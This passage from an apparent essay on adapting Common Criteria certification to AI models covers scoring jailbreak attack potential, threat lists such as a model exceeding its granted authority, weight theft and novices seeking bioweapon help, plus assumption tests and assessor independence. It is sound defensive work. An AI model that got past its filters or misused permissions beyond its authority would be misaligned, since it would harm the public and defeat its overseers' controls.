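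He considers two ways around this, but no scheme has worked out either one. A scheme could certify the process that produces new versions and examine samples, or it could certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. In our example, the core could be the gateway, the log and the weight store. The certificate would then remain useful against theft but hardly against the novice, because protection against the novice depends on the model and its filters.

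*Evidence-Centric Certification Maintenance for Learning-Enabled Systems Under Continuous Change* (Lopez-Flores and Muñoz, 2025) proposes keeping the evidence up to date instead. Each claim points to evidence for a particular version, and a graph connects requirements with controls, tests and results. After a significant change, the vendor repeats the affected tests, and people make the final decision. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* goes further and recommends monitoring the system's data continuously.

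Lopez-Flores and Muñoz ran their pilot on a small microcontroller that receives updates over a network. They say an AI version would also need records of the training data and the model, and evidence about changes in the data the model encounters. The graph is probably the harder problem, because an engineer can often tell which functions a patch to a router affects, while retraining can change almost any of a model's behaviour and so might affect every test.

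Attack potential has no settled scale for AI either. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (the British Standards Institution, not the German agency) proposes a new standard and argues that laboratories cannot apply the general table to deep learning without changes or extra guidance. It suggests measures such as computing time, the number of queries an attacker needs and whether the attacker can see inside the model.

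Laboratories need a way to limit their search. According to the proposal, about 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a common software flaw. With an agreed scale, a laboratory could skip attacks beyond the claimed attacker's ability.

Under the general table, if a layman gets past our model's filters within a week, using public information and a laptop, the attack scores 2 points and the model fails at every level. If the attack took an expert two months, it would score 14 and the model would pass AVA_VAN.3. Two laboratories could easily disagree about whether someone who is good at wording requests is an expert. It is also unclear what the score for T.EXCEEDS_AUTHORITY would measure, since the model needs no special access to misuse a permission it already has.

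AI may also lower the scores of attacks on ordinary products. The International Common Criteria Conference's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation* announced a panel that included the calculation of attack potential among the things AI is reshaping. The router attack scored 11 points as expert work. If a layman with an AI assistant could do it in the same time, it would score 5 and the router would fail.

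### Attempts to extend the Common Criteria to AI

The proposal on attack potential became an ISO project in September 2025, according to *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a page from the German standards institute DIN that lists it as a working draft. It began with image recognition, such as a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it. In ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), one of the project's editors describes work on attack scenarios for deep learning, including large language models, and for AI agents. Testing the scores on a model product is still a possible future project.

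A second ISO project started in February 2026 (DIN). According to ISO, it will provide notes on applying the existing assurance requirements and work units to AI, and a new class of AI-specific SFRs. Those SFRs could answer Patel's question about what a requirement for a learned component should state.

CLR Labs, a French testing laboratory, has taken a more conventional approach. Its modular Protection Profile for machine-learning systems, presented in ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), relies on ordinary penetration testing of AI-specific assets rather than focusing on tricking the model. This suits T.WEIGHT_THEFT, because a thief can copy the weights without tricking the model. The approach would do little about our novice, who needs only an account. The profile takes its assets from a draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, which is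 planned for publication in January 2027.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has been working with French laboratories since 2025 on general methods for evaluating products that contain AI models. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes the methods as based on the Common Criteria, with some extensions, and not tied to any particular use or evaluation level. They could help laboratories test many kinds of products, but somebody else would still have to decide which threats matter for each one.

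These projects mostly deal with attacks on AI systems. T.NOVICE_WEAPON doesn't require anyone to damage, deceive or steal the model, so a standard that protects AI systems from attackers could omit it.

### Who writes the list and who looks for gaps

Outsiders should be able to change the company's threat list before testing begins. Suppose a panel of biologists, security engineers, customers and public health officials reviews the draft. The panel may add threats, and the company may add more but may not delete the panel's. Because T.NOVICE_WEAPON covers only novices, the panel might add a threat involving a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step. That threat requires different tests, because a biologist's questions may look like ordinary research.

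If eight specialists each spent three weeks on the review, it would take 24 person-weeks before any testing. The company could fairly object that its own engineers know the model better, and that a panel member with ties to a rival might add threats just to delay the company. Letting the company write the first draft and publishing the panel's reasons would help with both problems. But detailed reasons could help someone make a weapon, so the panel would have to keep some of them private, and outsiders could not fully check its work.

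The assessor should then search for missing threats, a step that no Common Criteria work unit requires. A comparison with the four risks in the EU's code of practice shows that our list has no entry for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, for customers who use the model in cyberattacks, or for harmful manipulation. The company would have to add these threats or explain publicly why it left them out.

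A comparison like this cannot reveal a threat that the code also omits, so the assessor needs an open search as well. Two teams could search separately, then estimate the total number of threats with a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If one team finds 12 threats, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together the teams have found 14, so there may be one more. The estimate will be too low if the teams have similar training and overlook the same threats.

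Each added threat means more tests, and the search for threats could go on indefinitely without proving that the list is complete. The assessor should therefore report how many people searched, for how long and where, and avoid the word "complete". Practitioners have at least some interest in this stage, as the ICCC (2026) conference programme includes a talk by an evaluator from the laboratory Brightsight on deriving the security problem definition from risk management.

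### Tested assumptions and visible exclusions

Every assumption needs someone responsible for it and a way to find out if it is false. Common Criteria suggests that a buyer who must ensure that administrators are not malicious could put penalties in their contracts. That gives the assumption an owner, but it doesn't show whether the administrators are honest. Our company could do this:

| Assumption | Owner | Test | If the test fails |
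|---|---|---|---|
| A.TEST_ISOLATION | The head of model testing | Before each run, an independent team checks whether the test computers can contact a harmless outside server | The run does not start |
| A.TRUSTED_STAFF | The head of security | An employee who is in on the exercise asks colleagues to approve copying a dummy file | The company adds a third approver and repeats the exercise |
| A.LIMITED_PERMISSIONS | Each customer's administrator | Every three months, the company compares the permissions granted with those used | The company suspends the unused permissions |

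These tests take staff time and will sometimes delay a release. Every test also relies on further assumptions. The isolation check, for instance, works only if a computer that can't reach one server also can't reach others by a different route. The exercise with the dummy file shows whether employees follow the rules on an ordinary day, but not how they would respond to a large bribe. In such cases the company should mark the assumption as only partly tested, which would still give a reader more information than a Security Target does.

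Exclusions should be on the front page of the certificate, because buyers may read nothing else. In March 2025, the cybersecurity company Clavister announced that its "latest AI-powered software" had received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+. Clavister (2025) later clarified that the AI functionality was not part of the Security Target. The standard allowed the company to leave it out, but a customer who read only the announcement could easily have believed that a laboratory had evaluated the AI.

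Our certificate would state on its front page that it does not cover versions retrained by customers, hostile employees or models still in testing. The company could lose sales to a rival whose vaguer certificate looks safer. It may also argue that the list shows attackers where to look, and that customers will ignore a long one. A scheme could limit the front page to functions the company advertises and threats that could harm outsiders, and keep the details in the full document. Patel suggests publishing such information in a form that computers can check, though he is unsure whether procurement departments would use it.

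### Who assesses the model and when to start again

The company should pay for the assessment without choosing the assessors. It could pay a fixed fee to the certification body, which would pick one at random from a list of qualified teams. The team would receive the same fee whether the model passed or failed, and the company could not reward the team with the next contract.

The company would lose a team that already knows its systems, and a new team might need weeks to learn them. A more serious objection is that few teams can assess all of biological risks, computer security and the behaviour of AI agents, so a random draw might select a weak one. Evaluators are already under strain with ordinary products. ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026), by officials from Italy's cybersecurity agency, argues that manufacturers' use of AI in development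 makes products too complex for people to understand with the resources of a normal evaluation. At first, a scheme might have to draw separate specialists for each threat and let the company reject one of them, with a published reason.

Finally, the document should list the events that reopen it, so that the company does not decide alone whether a change is important.

| Event | What reopens |
|---|---|
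| A new version does clearly better on biology tests | T.NOVICE_WEAPON and its study |
| The company adds a tool | T.EXCEEDS_AUTHORITY, including combinations with existing tools |
| An assumption fails its test | The assumption and every threat that it ruled out |
| Someone demonstrates a harm that is not on the list | The whole threat list |

If the company updates the model every week and one update in ten triggers a two-week review, the assessors will spend about ten weeks a year on reviews. The company could avoid some reviews by splitting a large change into small ones, unless the assessors compare each version with the one they originally certified. The company might also hesitate to report incidents that would reopen the document, so customers and outside researchers should be able to report them directly to the certification body.

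Reviews must not delay urgent repairs. The company should install a fix immediately, and the certificate should read "under review" until the assessors finish. Customer contracts that require a valid certificate should accept "under review" for a limited time. Otherwise, those customers would face the same choice as the department with the unpatched router.
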